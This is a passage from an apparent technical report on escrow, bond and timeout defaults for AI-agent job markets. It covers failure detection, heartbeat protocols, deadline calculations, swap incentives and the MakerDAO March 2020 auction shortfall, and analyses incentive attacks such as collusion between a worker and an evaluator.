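Suppose a seller's exposure is capped at $100,000, and it has already made $90,000 in sales that buyers could still return. A hundred buyers' agents then each request a $1,000 offer at the same moment. If the operator counts only recorded sales against the cap, each offer fits within the remaining $10,000, so the operator approves all 100. If every buyer accepts, the seller's exposure reaches $190,000.

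To prevent this, the operator has to reserve part of the cap as soon as it makes an offer. Before each new offer, it calculates

available exposure = cap − (refundable sales + payments in escrow + orders fulfilled but not yet paid for + open offers).

The first ten offers use the remaining 10,000 dollars, and the operator refuses the other 90. The check and the reservation have to happen in one step, or two requests could both reserve the last 1,000 dollars. If a buyer lets an offer expire or gets its money back before the sale is complete, the amount reserved for that offer becomes available again under the cap.

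A rival could abuse reservations by repeatedly requesting ten offers and letting them expire, which would leave the seller with nothing to offer real customers. Short expiry times limit the damage. The operator could also charge a small deposit for each offer, which the buyer would lose by going silent.

The operator needs an overall cap as well as caps on individual sellers, because its pool covers more than refunds. The overall cap applies to the sum of everything the operator might owe from the pool. For example, if the pool holds $100,000 and the operator might owe $60,000 for refunds, $30,000 for late captures and $20,000 for other guarantees, the pool could cover any one of these amounts but not the $110,000 total.

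Bonds need the same care, because an earlier claim can use up money meant to guarantee a later job. In the public discussion of the job standard from Crapis and colleagues, one participant asked about an agent that has a reserve of 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, and guarantees a job with 1.5 ether. If an earlier claim then takes 1 ether, the remaining 1 ether can't cover the guarantee. A supporter of ERC-8210 replied that the contract would lock the 1.5 ether for that job as soon as the agent committed to it. An agent without enough unlocked money couldn't make the commitment.

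### How large the bond should be

A worker's bond makes it easier to deter empty deliveries. Without one, the chance of catching a cheat, *q*, has to be at least 0.6. With a bond of *B* dollars, a cheat that gets caught loses the bond as well as the price. By the condition from Sharma's PACT proposal, honest work costing 600 dollars is then the better choice if

*q* × (1,000 + *B*) ≥ 600.

| Worker's bond | Detection rate needed |
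|---:|---:|
| $0 | 0.60 |
| $200 | 0.50 |
| $500 | 0.40 |
| $1,000 | 0.30 |
| $2,000 | 0.20 |

A 500-dollar bond thus lowers the required rate from 0.6 to 0.4. At 0.4, a cheat keeps the price 60 percent of the time and loses the bond 40 percent of the time, so it expects 600 − 200 = 400 dollars, the same as an honest worker. Each further reduction requires a larger increase in the bond. Lowering the rate from 0.6 to 0.5 takes a 200-dollar bond, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 1,000 dollars to the bond. If a cheat knows that nobody will check, a bond of any size will fail to deter it.

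#### A bond for the judge

The party that judges the work may need a bond more than the worker does. Under the standard from Crapis and colleagues, if the evaluator stays silent after a good delivery, the client ends up 1,000 dollars better off than if it had paid.

A $1,000 bond cancels that gain. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the contract refunds the client and pays the bond to the worker. A client that judges its own jobs then gains nothing by staying silent. If a separate evaluator is secretly working with the client, the two together gain $1,000 and lose the $1,000 bond. With a $900 bond, they would still gain $100.

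A missed deadline is also easier to prove than a bad judgment, because the contract only has to check the time, while someone has to review the judgment. In the discussion of *ERC-8210*, one developer asked who decides that an evaluator has misbehaved, and described a system in which three other evaluators give a verdict within 48 hours.

Innocent outages make the bond expensive. If an honest evaluator crashes and misses the deadline on 2 percent of jobs, a 1,000-dollar bond costs it an average of 20 dollars a job. An evaluator that charges 10 dollars a job would lose money, so it has to raise its fee or become more reliable. A client that judges its own jobs is less exposed. In an outage it forfeits its 1,000-dollar bond but gets a 1,000-dollar refund, so if the work is good, it has only paid for that work.

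The bond would reward even worthless work. A worker that submitted an empty file just before the evaluator crashed would collect 1,000 dollars. A safer contract would hold the bond until a backup evaluator had checked the work.

### When an honest party loses its bond

A bond punishes an agent as harshly for a power failure as for fraud. Xue and Herlihy defend this by saying their premiums exist mainly to compensate honest parties rather than punish dishonest ones. Someone who waits two days for a refund suffers the same loss whatever the cause, and the operator of the crashed agent was better placed to prevent that loss.

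This argument justifies a penalty only as large as the harm, so it supports losing 10 dollars for delaying a swap but not losing all the tokens. Moonbeam, a blockchain network, requires workers to post a bond larger than the job's price, but it likewise limits the victim's payment to the damage an adjudicator finds, so nobody profits from being wronged.

A grace period removes penalties for short outages. If three-quarters of the evaluator's outages end within six hours, a six-hour grace period cuts missed deadlines from 2 percent of jobs to 0.5 percent and the average cost from 20 dollars to 5. The worker may wait six hours longer for its money. The Agentic Settlement Protocol similarly includes a safety margin before the buyer can reclaim the money, which gives the operator time for ordinary delays.

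A graduated penalty grows with the length of the outage. The evaluator could lose 50 dollars an hour, so a three-hour outage would cost it 150 dollars and a 20-hour outage would cost it the whole 1,000-dollar bond. But the client's refund also has to wait the full 20 hours. If the refund came after six hours, the client could gain 1,000 dollars from its evaluator's silence while the evaluator lost only 300.

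Bonds also tie up money. An evaluator with 50 open jobs and a 1,000-dollar bond on each needs 50,000 dollars. At 10 percent annual interest, tying up each bond for a week costs only 1.92 dollars, which a large company can easily afford. An equally reliable evaluator with 5,000 dollars can take only five jobs at a time. To take 50, it would have to cut each bond to 100 dollars. In a swap, each party also needs some money on the other's blockchain before it can put down a deposit there.

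Insurance lets poorer parties take part. If an evaluator misses 2 percent of its deadlines, insuring 800 dollars of its 1,000 dollar bond costs 16 dollars a job, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. The evaluator then puts up only 200 dollars, and the insurer locks up the rest. The insurer can spread its risk over many evaluators, provided they don't all fail at once because they use the same cloud provider.

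However, insurance weakens the reason for having a bond. If an insured evaluator stays silent to help the client, it loses 200 dollars and the client gains 1,000, so together they make 800 dollars at the insurer's expense. The insurer could refuse claims for deliberate silence, but it would need a way to tell deliberate silence from a crash. Without one, the evaluator has to risk the full 1,000 dollars itself, which small evaluators often can't afford.

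## Telling a stopped agent from a slow one, and how long to wait

Refunds, bonds and expiring permissions all take effect after a period of silence, and silence looks the same whatever caused it. Suppose the worker on the 1,000-dollar job promised a result by noon, and at half past twelve nothing has arrived. The worker may have crashed, it may be waiting for a slow website, or it may have sent the file an hour ago over a network that hasn't delivered it yet. If nothing limits how long messages can take, no length of silence can show which of these happened. Every fallback default therefore relies on a guess that the agent has stopped, and the designer has to choose how long to wait before making that guess.

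### What Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach a joint decision if even one of them may stop without warning and messages and computations can take any length of time.

The proof's assumptions about the network and about failures were generous. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps very late. At most one computer fails, and it does so by stopping, not by sending false messages. But the computers have no shared clock, can't use timeouts and can't detect that another computer has stopped. The proof thus assumed that a stopped computer looks like a slow one, and showed that agreement can't be guaranteed under these conditions.

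The argument is easier to follow with three computers that must agree whether to pay or refund.

1. Some starting position leaves both outcomes open. Otherwise, you could start from votes that always lead to a refund and change them one at a time until they always led to payment. At some point, changing a single vote would switch the outcome. But the computer with that vote might crash before telling anyone, and the other two would then decide the same way in both cases.
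2. From any position that leaves both outcomes open, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave both open. If it couldn't, the outcome would depend on one step by one computer. The others have to be able to decide without that computer, since it may have crashed, but they can't tell whether it took the step.
3. Repeating the second stage forever delivers every message and gives every computer endless turns, but nobody ever decides.

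No computer crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to make the run endless, because the procedure must always be able to continue without any one computer.

The proof shows that such a run exists, not that it is likely. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, which could assume realistic limits on delay or use procedures that finish with probability 1. They also gave a procedure that works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none dies later.

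The theorem also doesn't prevent an escrow contract from refunding a client at noon, because the contract has a clock and doesn't need the worker's agreement. The result applies more directly to the hotel and the airline in two-phase commit, which have to reach the same decision. Fischer and colleagues say every such protocol has a "window of vulnerability" in which one delayed computer can make all the others wait indefinitely.

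### How time limits make progress possible

A decade later, Chandra and Toueg showed in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* how computers can reach agreement by guessing which of them have crashed, even if many of the guesses are wrong. Each computer regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If one receives no message from another before a timeout, it adds that computer to a list of suspects. If a message arrives later, it removes the computer from the list and lengthens the timeout for that computer.

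Suppose the timeout starts at 25 seconds and a message arrives after 40. The timeout might then rise to 50 seconds. If delays never exceed 45 seconds, that computer won't raise another false alarm. Nobody has to know the 45-second limit in advance, but some limit must hold at least long enough to finish the task. The method for this kind of detector also needs a majority of the computers to keep working. The safety margin *M* for issuing an airline ticket rests on a stronger assumption, because its designers fixed the delays beforehand.

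In Chandra and Toueg's method, the computers may never decide if delays keep growing and the guesses stay wrong, but they will never make conflicting decisions. A wrong guess there can only delay or prevent a decision, while in an escrow that refunds on timeout it moves 1,000 dollars, and the standard has no step for moving the money back. A designer can reduce the harm by letting an early suspicion trigger only easily reversed steps, such as alerting the principal or blocking new orders, and by setting a much later deadline for the refund.

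Another option is to shut down an agent once it is suspected of having stopped, even if it is only slow. Chandra and Toueg mention Isis, a system that forced a wrongly suspected process to crash. An expired lease works similarly, since an agent that returns late can no longer pay anyone. This prevents conflicting payments, but a worker that was only slow still loses the 600 dollars it spent on the job.

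### What a heartbeat proves

A signed heartbeat proves that a program with the agent's key was running when it signed the message, and that the message arrived. It doesn't prove that the program is still running, making progress, or doing what its principal wants.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into precise rules, though the protocol is an early draft that no standards body has endorsed. Each agent reports to a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from once a second to once every five minutes. If the agent sends nothing for 2.5 intervals, the server marks it "unreachable". In the paper's example, an agent with a ten-second interval last reports at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. Any later message from the agent removes the mark.

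Waiting for 2.5 intervals allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. If the network loses one heartbeat in 100, independently of the others, the chance of losing any particular two in a row is 1 in 10,000. An agent that sends a heartbeat every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, so the server would wrongly mark a healthy agent unreachable about once a day. That error rate is tolerable on a dashboard but far too high for a rule that cancels a 1,000-dollar job.

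An agent can also send heartbeats while its work is stuck, for instance if a separate part of the program sends them. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop and including a count of completed steps. If the agent has a task in progress and the count doesn't rise for a set time, the server marks it "stalled".

| | Work is advancing | Work has stopped |
|---|---|---|
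| Heartbeats arrive | Healthy | Stalled |
| Heartbeats don't arrive | Unreachable, but may still deliver | Unreachable, and may never deliver |

The server can't tell the two cases in the bottom row apart. An agent that has lost its connection to the server might be an hour from finishing good work. The server can optionally check by contacting the agent directly. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting. If it doesn't, it may have crashed, or the same network fault may be blocking both routes.

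The progress counter has limits as well. It rises whenever the agent calls a model, uses a tool or sends a message, so an agent that repeats the same failed search all night appears to be making progress. A maximum duration for the task would catch this, if someone knows roughly how long the task should take. A compromised agent can also report a false count.

Treating every pause as a stall and closing the session would lose work that the agent could have resumed. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied records that included 178,799 sessions from a single day of real use and found that sessions often wait minutes or hours between steps, keeping their data but using no computing power. Gosmar and colleagues exempt tasks that are waiting for approval, more input or another agent's result, but the agent has to report that it is waiting.

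Someone also has to read the signals, as Lobstar Wilde's unnoticed six-hour outage showed.

### The cost of refusing to guess

An agent can avoid wrong guesses by refusing to continue until the facts are clear. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested LoopSkill, a system that takes this approach with agents that fix software. It keeps an official record of each job and accepts a new step only if the task, the files and the report all match the record.

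If LoopSkill sends an application a request to start a worker and gets an error message, the application may have started the worker anyway, and a second request could put two workers on the same job. LoopSkill therefore searches for the worker instead of repeating the request, and continues only if it finds exactly one match. If the result is still unclear after a limited number of checks, it leaves the job blocked.

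The researchers compared three setups on the same 20 real software problems, for a total of 60 runs. Each run had 30 minutes. They then scored the code with hidden tests, whether or not the agent had reported that it was finished. Two runs produced no valid score.

| Setup | Correct fixes |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent with a separate reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill, with a coordinator, a coding agent and a reviewer | 7 of 19 |

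LoopSkill didn't formally complete any of its 19 scored jobs, including the seven with correct fixes. An escrow that paid only on formal completion would have paid none of the seven successful workers.

Only three of the 19 jobs stopped because LoopSkill couldn't establish what had happened outside it. Another 14 failed because of record-keeping errors, such as a report with the wrong file identifier, and two broke other rules. Zhao and colleagues conclude that LoopSkill relied on language models for too much exact record-keeping, and that ordinary software should fill in the identifiers and check for duplicate tasks. That change would probably fix more failures than loosening the rules about uncertainty, but an unclear result would still need a time limit.

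The study is too small to measure reliably what an agent loses by being cautious. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs and cut the number after seeing some of the results. On the 18 problems where both versions got a score, the agent with a reviewer solved four that LoopSkill didn't, and LoopSkill solved none that the other agent didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also didn't measure how many wrong steps LoopSkill prevented, so the experiment shows some of the drawbacks of refusing to act but not the benefits. The 30-minute limit also puts LoopSkill at a disadvantage, because it was designed for much longer jobs.

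### A waiting time for the 1,000-dollar job

The client can calculate a reasonable deadline from four estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| μ | Average time a working agent needs to finish | 2 hours |
| *p* | Chance that the agent is already dead | 5% |
| *L* | Loss from cancelling a job that is still alive | $600 |
| *c* | Cost of keeping the money locked | $1 an hour |

Suppose completion times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a live worker is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already worked. The chance that it is still busy after *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/μ). The expected loss from a deadline of *T* hours is

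(1 − *p*) × *L* × e^(−*T*/μ) + *p* × *c* × *T*.

The first part of the formula is the cost of cancelling live jobs, which falls as the deadline gets longer, and the second is the cost of waiting for dead agents, which rises. The formula leaves out the cost of keeping money locked while a live agent works, because the client would bear nearly all of that cost under any fairly long deadline.

The best deadline is the point at which another hour would save as much as it costs:

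(1 − *p*) × (*L*/μ) × e^(−*T*/μ) = *p* × *c*.

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = μ × ln[(1 − *p*) × *L* / (*p* × *c* × μ)].

In the example, *T* = 2 × ln(570/0.1), or about 17.3 hours. If locked money costs 20 dollars an hour, perhaps because the client can't hire anyone else until it gets the refund, *T* falls to about 11.3 hours.

The client waits about 17 hours for a job that takes two on average because cancelling a live job is as bad as 600 hours of waiting, and because the client initially sees only a 5 percent chance that the agent is dead. That chance rises to about 13 percent after two hours of silence, about 51 percent after six, and 99.7 percent after 17.3.

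The table shows the expected loss for several deadlines.

| Deadline | At $1 an hour | At $20 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | $547 | $547 |
| 2 hours | $210 | $212 |
| 11.3 hours | $2.57 | $13.31 |
| 17.3 hours | $0.97 | $17.40 |
| 24 hours | $1.20 | $24.00 |
| 7 days | $8.40 | $168.00 |

Setting the deadline too early costs much more than setting it somewhat late. At a dollar an hour, a 24-hour deadline costs only 23 cents more than the best deadline, while a two-hour deadline costs over 200 dollars more.

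The average completion time affects the best deadline most. If it is four hours instead of two, and waiting costs a dollar an hour, the best deadline rises from 17 hours to 32. Doubling the loss from a wrong cancellation adds only 1.4 hours, and raising the chance that the agent has stopped from 5 to 20 percent shortens the wait by about three hours. A marketplace should therefore put more effort into recording how long similar jobs take than into estimating crash rates.

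#### Using heartbeats to decide sooner

The calculation treats the missing result as the only evidence. Suppose the agent also sends heartbeats, and a live agent loses contact for a whole hour in only one job out of 1,000. After an hour without a heartbeat, the chance that the agent is dead is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001),

or about 98 percent. Without heartbeats, it would take almost 14 hours of silence to become that certain.

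Cancelling at that point would cost about 11 dollars on average, because there is still a 2 percent chance of losing 600 dollars. A client that loses 20 dollars an hour should cancel straight away. One that loses a dollar an hour can wait a few more hours in case the agent reconnects. Under ERC-8183, the escrow contract itself has only the expiry time to go by, but the evaluator could act on the missing heartbeats, since it may reject a funded job before the deadline.

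### Where the formula fails

Some jobs take far longer than an exponential distribution predicts, because a worker may get stuck behind a rate limit or need a document from someone on holiday. Suppose the average is still two hours, but the chance that a live worker is still busy after *T* hours is 4/(2 + *T*)². Half of all jobs finish within 50 minutes, but about one in 90 takes longer than 17.3 hours, compared with one in 5,700 under the exponential distribution. The best deadline at a dollar an hour becomes 43 hours. Keeping the 17-hour deadline would cost about 7 dollars a job, twice as much as the 43-hour deadline.

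Choosing between these distributions requires data on real jobs, and little exists. *Heddle* (2026), which proposes a way to schedule coding agents during training, reports that the slowest run took more than four times as long as the median. This ratio shows that average times are a poor guide to the slowest jobs, but not which formula to use. It doesn't establish a heavy tail, because the slowest of 100 runs with exponential times would typically take about seven times the median. Chang and colleagues found that tasks using the same component can differ in duration by a factor of up to 32, so a marketplace should also avoid using one average for different kinds of jobs.

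The formula also assumes that each agent fails independently. Suppose 200 workers run on the same cloud service, and it goes down for 20 hours when each is halfway through a job like the one in the example. With a 17-hour deadline, every job expires. At 300 dollars of work done per job, the workers lose 60,000 dollars, although they could have resumed three hours after the deadline. Agents that use the same model provider or payment service can also fail together. Sun and colleagues similarly note that evaluators may share models, prompts or tools and therefore make the same errors.

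When many agents stop responding at once, the cause is probably a shared outage rather than separate crashes. A marketplace could then extend all affected deadlines by up to 24 hours. It would need a trustworthy way to declare an outage and a limit on extensions, because otherwise whoever declares outages could keep clients' money locked.

The client can sometimes give a slow agent's task to a second agent while the first keeps working. Large computing systems often do this with slow tasks, using whichever result arrives first. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that slow agents delayed teams with fixed assignments more than teams whose members could take over each other's work. Duplicating a task suits a job such as summarising documents, where the only harm is the extra work. If the job is to buy a flight, the second agent has to make sure that the first hasn't already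 bought one.

### Deadlines in practice

The reference code that Crapis and colleagues include in ERC-8183 rejects any job that would expire within five minutes of its creation. For a job with the shortest allowed expiry, the parties may have to agree on a price, fund the escrow, do the work and get a verdict in about five minutes. The code also lets the client fund a job until the second it expires. The text of the standard requires only that the expiry be in the future, and neither the text nor the code sets a maximum.

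For the 1,000-dollar job, 96 percent of live workers would still be busy after five minutes. The minimum stops a client from entering a time that has passed or is about to, but it is almost no help in estimating how long a job needs.

The one-day minimum that Nicholas of CardZero suggested for wallets would run from funding, so time spent negotiating wouldn't reduce it. A day is close to the best deadline for the example, which the formula puts at 26 hours if the only cost of locked money is 10 percent annual interest, or about 1.1 cents an hour on 1,000 dollars.

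A day would be far too long to wait on some smaller jobs. A one-dollar job might last a minute on average, cost the worker 60 cents and tie up money at a cost of a tenth of a cent an hour. With the same 5 percent chance of a dead agent, the formula gives a wait of about 13 minutes. A wallet could calculate a minimum wait for each type of job instead of using one figure for all of them.

The deadline in ERC-8183 also has to cover the work and its evaluation. If the worker delivers two hours into a seven-day deadline and the evaluator has crashed, the money stays locked for almost seven more days. In the public discussion of the standard from Crapis and colleagues, Sentinel's operators argued that clients need a stronger guarantee than an eventual refund. CardZero's evaluator software runs every two minutes, so an hour of silence after delivery would be suspicious for jobs it can judge automatically.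 Separate deadlines for delivery and evaluation would let a contract switch to a backup evaluator without rushing the worker.

Clients don't always weigh these tradeoffs when they choose deadlines. In *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, the operator of a job market for AI agents reports that short deadlines left workers too little time for good work, while long ones locked up clients' money needlessly. Default deadlines based on the complexity of the task helped. But clients chose very different deadlines for the same task depending on whether they saw the warning "your funds are at risk after X hours" or a plain statement of the job's deadline.

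The operator gives no figures and doesn't say which wording led to longer deadlines. A warning about funds at risk seems likely to make clients choose shorter deadlines. They would then get their money back sooner if the worker had crashed, but more jobs would expire while still in progress. A marketplace could test this by showing each wording to a random half of its clients, then comparing the deadlines they choose and how many workers deliver too late.

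## Who profits when an agent falls silent

An agent may stop answering because it would gain from the default, and someone else who would gain may knock it offline. A waiting time calculated from crash rates accounts only for accidental failures. The default should also ensure that nobody gains by feigning a failure or causing one.

### Six ways to profit

The table shows one way to exploit each default in the running example, where the work costs the worker 600 dollars, sells for 1,000 and is worth 1,400 to the client. In the last row, the worker has also posted a 500-dollar bond.

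| Default | How someone profits | Gain | Gain if all goes well | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refund the payer | A client gets the work and keeps the evaluator silent until the deadline | $1,400 | $400 | Worker, $600 |
| Pay the worker | A worker submits an empty file while the client's agent is down | $1,000 | $400 | Client, $1,000 |
| Wait for a person | A worker that has done nothing demands payment for agreeing to a refund | Up to $1,000 | $400 | Client, the same amount |
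| Let authority expire | A client that pays on delivery gets the work and lets its agent's authority lapse | $1,400 | $400 | Worker, $600 |
| Have another process finish | A rival knocks the worker offline halfway and takes over the job | $700 | $0 | Worker, $300 |
| Make the silent party pay | A client knocks the worker offline just before delivery and collects the bond | $500 | $400 | Worker, $1,100 |

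The third row applies when a freeze ends only if both sides agree. A worker that has spent nothing can wait indefinitely, while the client has 1,000 dollars locked up. If the worker demands 300 dollars to sign, the client recovers 700 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. After delivery, the client has the advantage because it already has the work, and a worker that has spent 600 dollars would rather accept 300 than get nothing. An arbitrator who can decide alone ends this bargaining, as long as they respond.

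In the fourth row there is no escrow, so the worker has to pursue the 1,000 dollars the client still owes. Outsiders can also profit when authority expires. A trader who can delay a rival's messages to an exchange for a minute may trigger the exchange's timer, which cancels all the rival's orders.

The rival in the fifth row collects the full price for doing only the last 300 dollars of work. Paying each worker for its share reduces the rival's temptation. If each gets 500 dollars for its half, the rival gains 200 dollars instead of 700, and the original worker also gains 200.

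A large bond paid to the client can give the client a reason to make the worker fail. The client gains 400 dollars from a finished job, so it gains more from the worker's failure if the bond exceeds that amount. With a 500-dollar bond, it gains only 100 dollars more, which may not cover the cost and legal risk of an attack on the worker. A 2,000-dollar bond lets a client deter empty deliveries while catching only one in five, but it would also make the attack worth 1,600 dollars more to the client than the finished job.

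Some of these abuses are easier than others. Those in rows five and six require attacking somebody else's computer, but a client with a friendly evaluator only has to do nothing, and to outsiders it looks like the victim of a crash.

### The free option in a swap

An agent can also profit by falling silent when prices move, as in the sore loser attack. Suppose that when the agent has to reveal the secret, the dealer's tokens are equally likely to be worth 1,100 or 900 dollars. If the agent completes the 1,000-dollar swap only at the higher price, it gains 50 dollars on average at the dealer's expense. Traders normally pay for the right to buy at a fixed price, which they call an option, but in a plain swap the agent gets it for free.

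Earlier research had mostly treated this as an advantage for the party that starts the swap. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) showed that either party may have a reason to abandon the swap. In its model, Alice is in the agent's position and Bob is in the dealer's. Alice offers an agreed number of her tokens for one of Bob's and locks hers first. After her blockchain confirms the lock, Bob decides whether to lock his token. After his blockchain confirms that lock, Alice decides whether to reveal the secret. If she reveals it, Bob always collects her tokens, because he would otherwise have nothing.

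At each step, the party compares what it expects to have if it continues with what it would have if it stopped. Xu and colleagues work backwards from the last decision. Alice reveals the secret only if the price of Bob's token, measured in hers, is above

*P*₃ = *P*\* × e^((*r* − μ)τ_b − *r*(ε + 2τ_a)) / (1 + α).

*P*\* is the agreed price, and α is the extra value a party puts on completing the swap, whether because it wants the other token or cares about its reputation. *r* is the hourly rate at which a delayed payment loses value, and μ is the hourly trend in the price. τ_a and τ_b are the confirmation times on Alice's and Bob's blockchains, and ε is the time Bob needs to notice the secret.

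In their main example, Bob's token starts at a price of 2, α is 0.3, *r* is 1 percent, τ_b is four hours and the price's hourly volatility is 10 percent. The calculations below add a τ_a of three hours, an ε of one hour and an upward trend of 0.2 percent an hour. With an agreed price of 2, Alice continues only if the token is worth more than about 1.48.

Bob has to anticipate this, so he locks his token only if its price is between about 1.18 and 2.39. If the price is higher, he would rather keep the token. If it is lower, he expects Alice to walk away and sees no point in tying up his token for hours. According to Xu and colleagues, Alice starts the swap only if the agreed price is between 1.5 and 2.5. At a lower price Bob would probably drop out, and at a higher one she would be paying too much.

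The success rate is the chance that the price is within Bob's range when he decides and above Alice's limit when she decides. With these numbers it is about 71 percent. Bob leaves in about 14 percent of swaps, nearly always because his token has risen in value, and Alice leaves in another 14 percent because it has fallen. Halving the volatility raises the success rate to about 97 percent.

#### What a deposit changes

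Xu and colleagues then let both parties put down equal deposits. If one quits, the other receives both deposits. The table shows the effect of a deposit of 0.2 of Alice's tokens, a tenth of the agreed price.

| | No deposit | Deposit of 0.2 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice continues above | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| Bob continues between | 1.18 and 2.39 | 0 and 2.59 |
| Success rate | 71% | 87% |

Bob no longer has a lower limit, because if he locks a nearly worthless token and Alice leaves, he gets her deposit. Another variant of the model lets Bob choose how much to lock after seeing the latest price, which also makes swaps more likely to succeed because he can adjust the amount instead of leaving.

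The percentages are illustrative. An hourly volatility of 10 percent corresponds to about 940 percent a year, while bitcoin's annual volatility is usually below 100 percent, so price changes alone would cause far fewer swaps between major tokens to fail. But few traders would value completion at an extra 30 percent, and with a smaller bonus more swaps would fail. Members of the trading platform Bisq, which requires deposits, told Xu and colleagues that 3 to 5 percent of trades fail and go to arbitration, and more when prices are volatile.

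The deposits also need someone who can observe both blockchains and decide who quit. Xu and colleagues assumed a trusted automatic service would do this, but knew of none that existed. Bisq uses human arbitrators. Xu and colleagues' model counts any delay as quitting, even one caused by a crash.

### Ten minutes of silence at MakerDAO

In March 2020, automated bidders at MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, stopped bidding, and others made millions of dollars as a result. Borrowers there lock up ether worth at least 150 percent of their loan and receive DAI, a stablecoin worth about one dollar. If the ether's value falls below that level, anyone can trigger an auction in which programs called keepers compete to buy it.

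*An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two phases of bidding. Keepers first offer rising amounts of DAI for all the ether. Once a bid covers the whole debt, they compete to accept less ether for the same amount of DAI, and the borrower gets back the remaining ether.

The weak point was the rule for closing an auction. Kjäer (2021) explains in *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* that a bid won if nobody improved on it within ten minutes. Silence therefore counted as a sign that the price was fair, much as it counts as a sign that the work is good in an escrow that pays by default.

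On 12 March, ether lost more than 30 percent of its value in a few hours. Traders rushed to move their money, which drove transaction fees up sharply, and many transactions were delayed or failed. Suppose a borrower owed 1,000 DAI against ether worth 1,500 dollars, one keeper bid 0.01 DAI for the ether, and no other bid reached the blockchain in time. The keeper would get the ether for a cent, MakerDAO would be short by 1,000 DAI, and the borrower would lose the 500 dollars of ether that a normal auction would have protected.

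According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the system depended on about four active bidders, called keepers, each running one or more bots. The keeper run by MakerDAO's own foundation couldn't bid for several hours because of technical problems. Another ran out of DAI and couldn't bid until it found more. The remaining two submitted many of the near-zero bids.

MakerDAO counted 4,447 auctions, involving the loans of about 1,200 borrowers, which left a shortfall of at least 5.4 million DAI. Kjäer counted only ether auctions and found 4,094 on 12 and 13 March. Fewer than 30 percent of them raised enough to cover the debt, compared with 97 percent before the crash. Between three and four in the afternoon on 12 March, nearly 800 auctions ended, and at least three-quarters of them sold ether for almost nothing while its market price was between 110 and 140 dollars.

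Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that bidders won over $8 million of ether with bids of zero. That roughly matches the shortfall, since loans of 5.4 million DAI at the minimum collateral ratio would have been backed by about $8.1 million of ether. Borrowers whose ether went to those bidders lost all of it. To cover the shortfall, MakerDAO created 20,980 of its own MKR tokens and sold them for 5.3 million DAI, which diluted existing holders.

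#### Did someone cause the silence?

*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) attributes the zero bids to a deliberate attack that clogged the network. Kjäer is more cautious but relays an outside analysis of how it could have worked. Some addresses sent transactions with fees slightly too low to succeed, then replaced them more than 20 times a minute. This overloaded some of the network's computers. It also distorted the fee estimates that keepers relied on, so their bids carried fees that were too low and got stuck. Many keepers never checked whether a bid had gone through.

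MakerDAO found too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. The case therefore proves that some bidders profited from the others' silence, but not that they caused it. The closing rule rewarded them equally either way.

#### Replacing the closing rule

On 13 March, MKR holders voted to extend the ten-minute wait to six hours. From 17 March until Kjäer's data end in November 2020, every ether auction covered its debt. A longer wait is riskier for the leading bidder, whose money stays locked while the price may move. MakerDAO later capped the total debt up for auction at 20 million DAI, partly so that bidders wouldn't run out of funds again.

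MakerDAO's *MIP45* (2021) then replaced the auction itself. In the new version, the price starts high and falls, and a buyer takes the ether at the current price and pays at once. In an example from MakerDAO's *Liquidation 2.0 Module*, the reference price is 1,000 DAI, the auction starts at 1,200, and a limit set at 60 percent of the starting price prevents purchases below 720. The contract also blocks purchases once the auction has run too long, and someone then has to restart it from the latest reference price.

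If no one bids now, the ether stays unsold instead of going to one person for a cent. MakerDAO still bears a risk, because the debt stays uncovered while the market may keep falling, and the reference price is one to two hours old. Kjäer reported in August 2021 that nearly all the new auctions had covered their debts, but the system had not yet gone through a comparable crash.

An escrow that pays the worker by default can fail in the same way as the old auctions. If its objection window closes while the network is congested, the client can't object in time, even if their agent is running and has found that the file is empty. The six-hour extension suggests basing the window's length on how long a transaction can take on the network's worst day.

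### When the worker is also the evaluator

Some forms of cheating work even when no one falls silent. In the public discussion of the job standard from Crapis and colleagues, the user agenttech described a worker that also controls the evaluator through a second address. The worker submits an empty file, the evaluator approves it, and the worker receives the client's 1,000 dollars. The job ends as "completed", so the deadline never triggers a refund, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone was harmed.

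A contract can block one address from holding both roles, but it can't detect whether two addresses belong to the same person. Participants suggested having outside services estimate whether two addresses are related, for example by checking where their funding came from, though a careful cheat could get around that check by funding them through different routes.

Choosing evaluators at random makes the fraud less reliable. In Bakugo32's version, an evaluator's chance of selection rises with the size of its deposit, and a new evaluator must wait about a day to receive jobs. A cheat that controls a tenth of all deposits would get its own evaluator in one job out of ten, so it would earn an average of 100 dollars per empty file, compared with 400 dollars for honest work. But empty files take no effort, and the cheat can submit hundreds. If it also had to post a bond and lose it whenever an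 honest evaluator rejected its work, any bond above about 111 dollars would make the scheme unprofitable.

A contract that draws a new evaluator after each missed deadline protects honest workers, but the cheat can also exploit it by knocking evaluators offline until its own is drawn. If the cheat controls one of ten equally likely evaluators and none can be drawn twice, its odds rise from 10 percent with one draw to 30 percent with three. With unlimited draws, it always succeeds eventually. For the related problem of a draw that picks the worker itself, agenttech suggested cancelling the assignment after about three attempts, and the same cap would help here.

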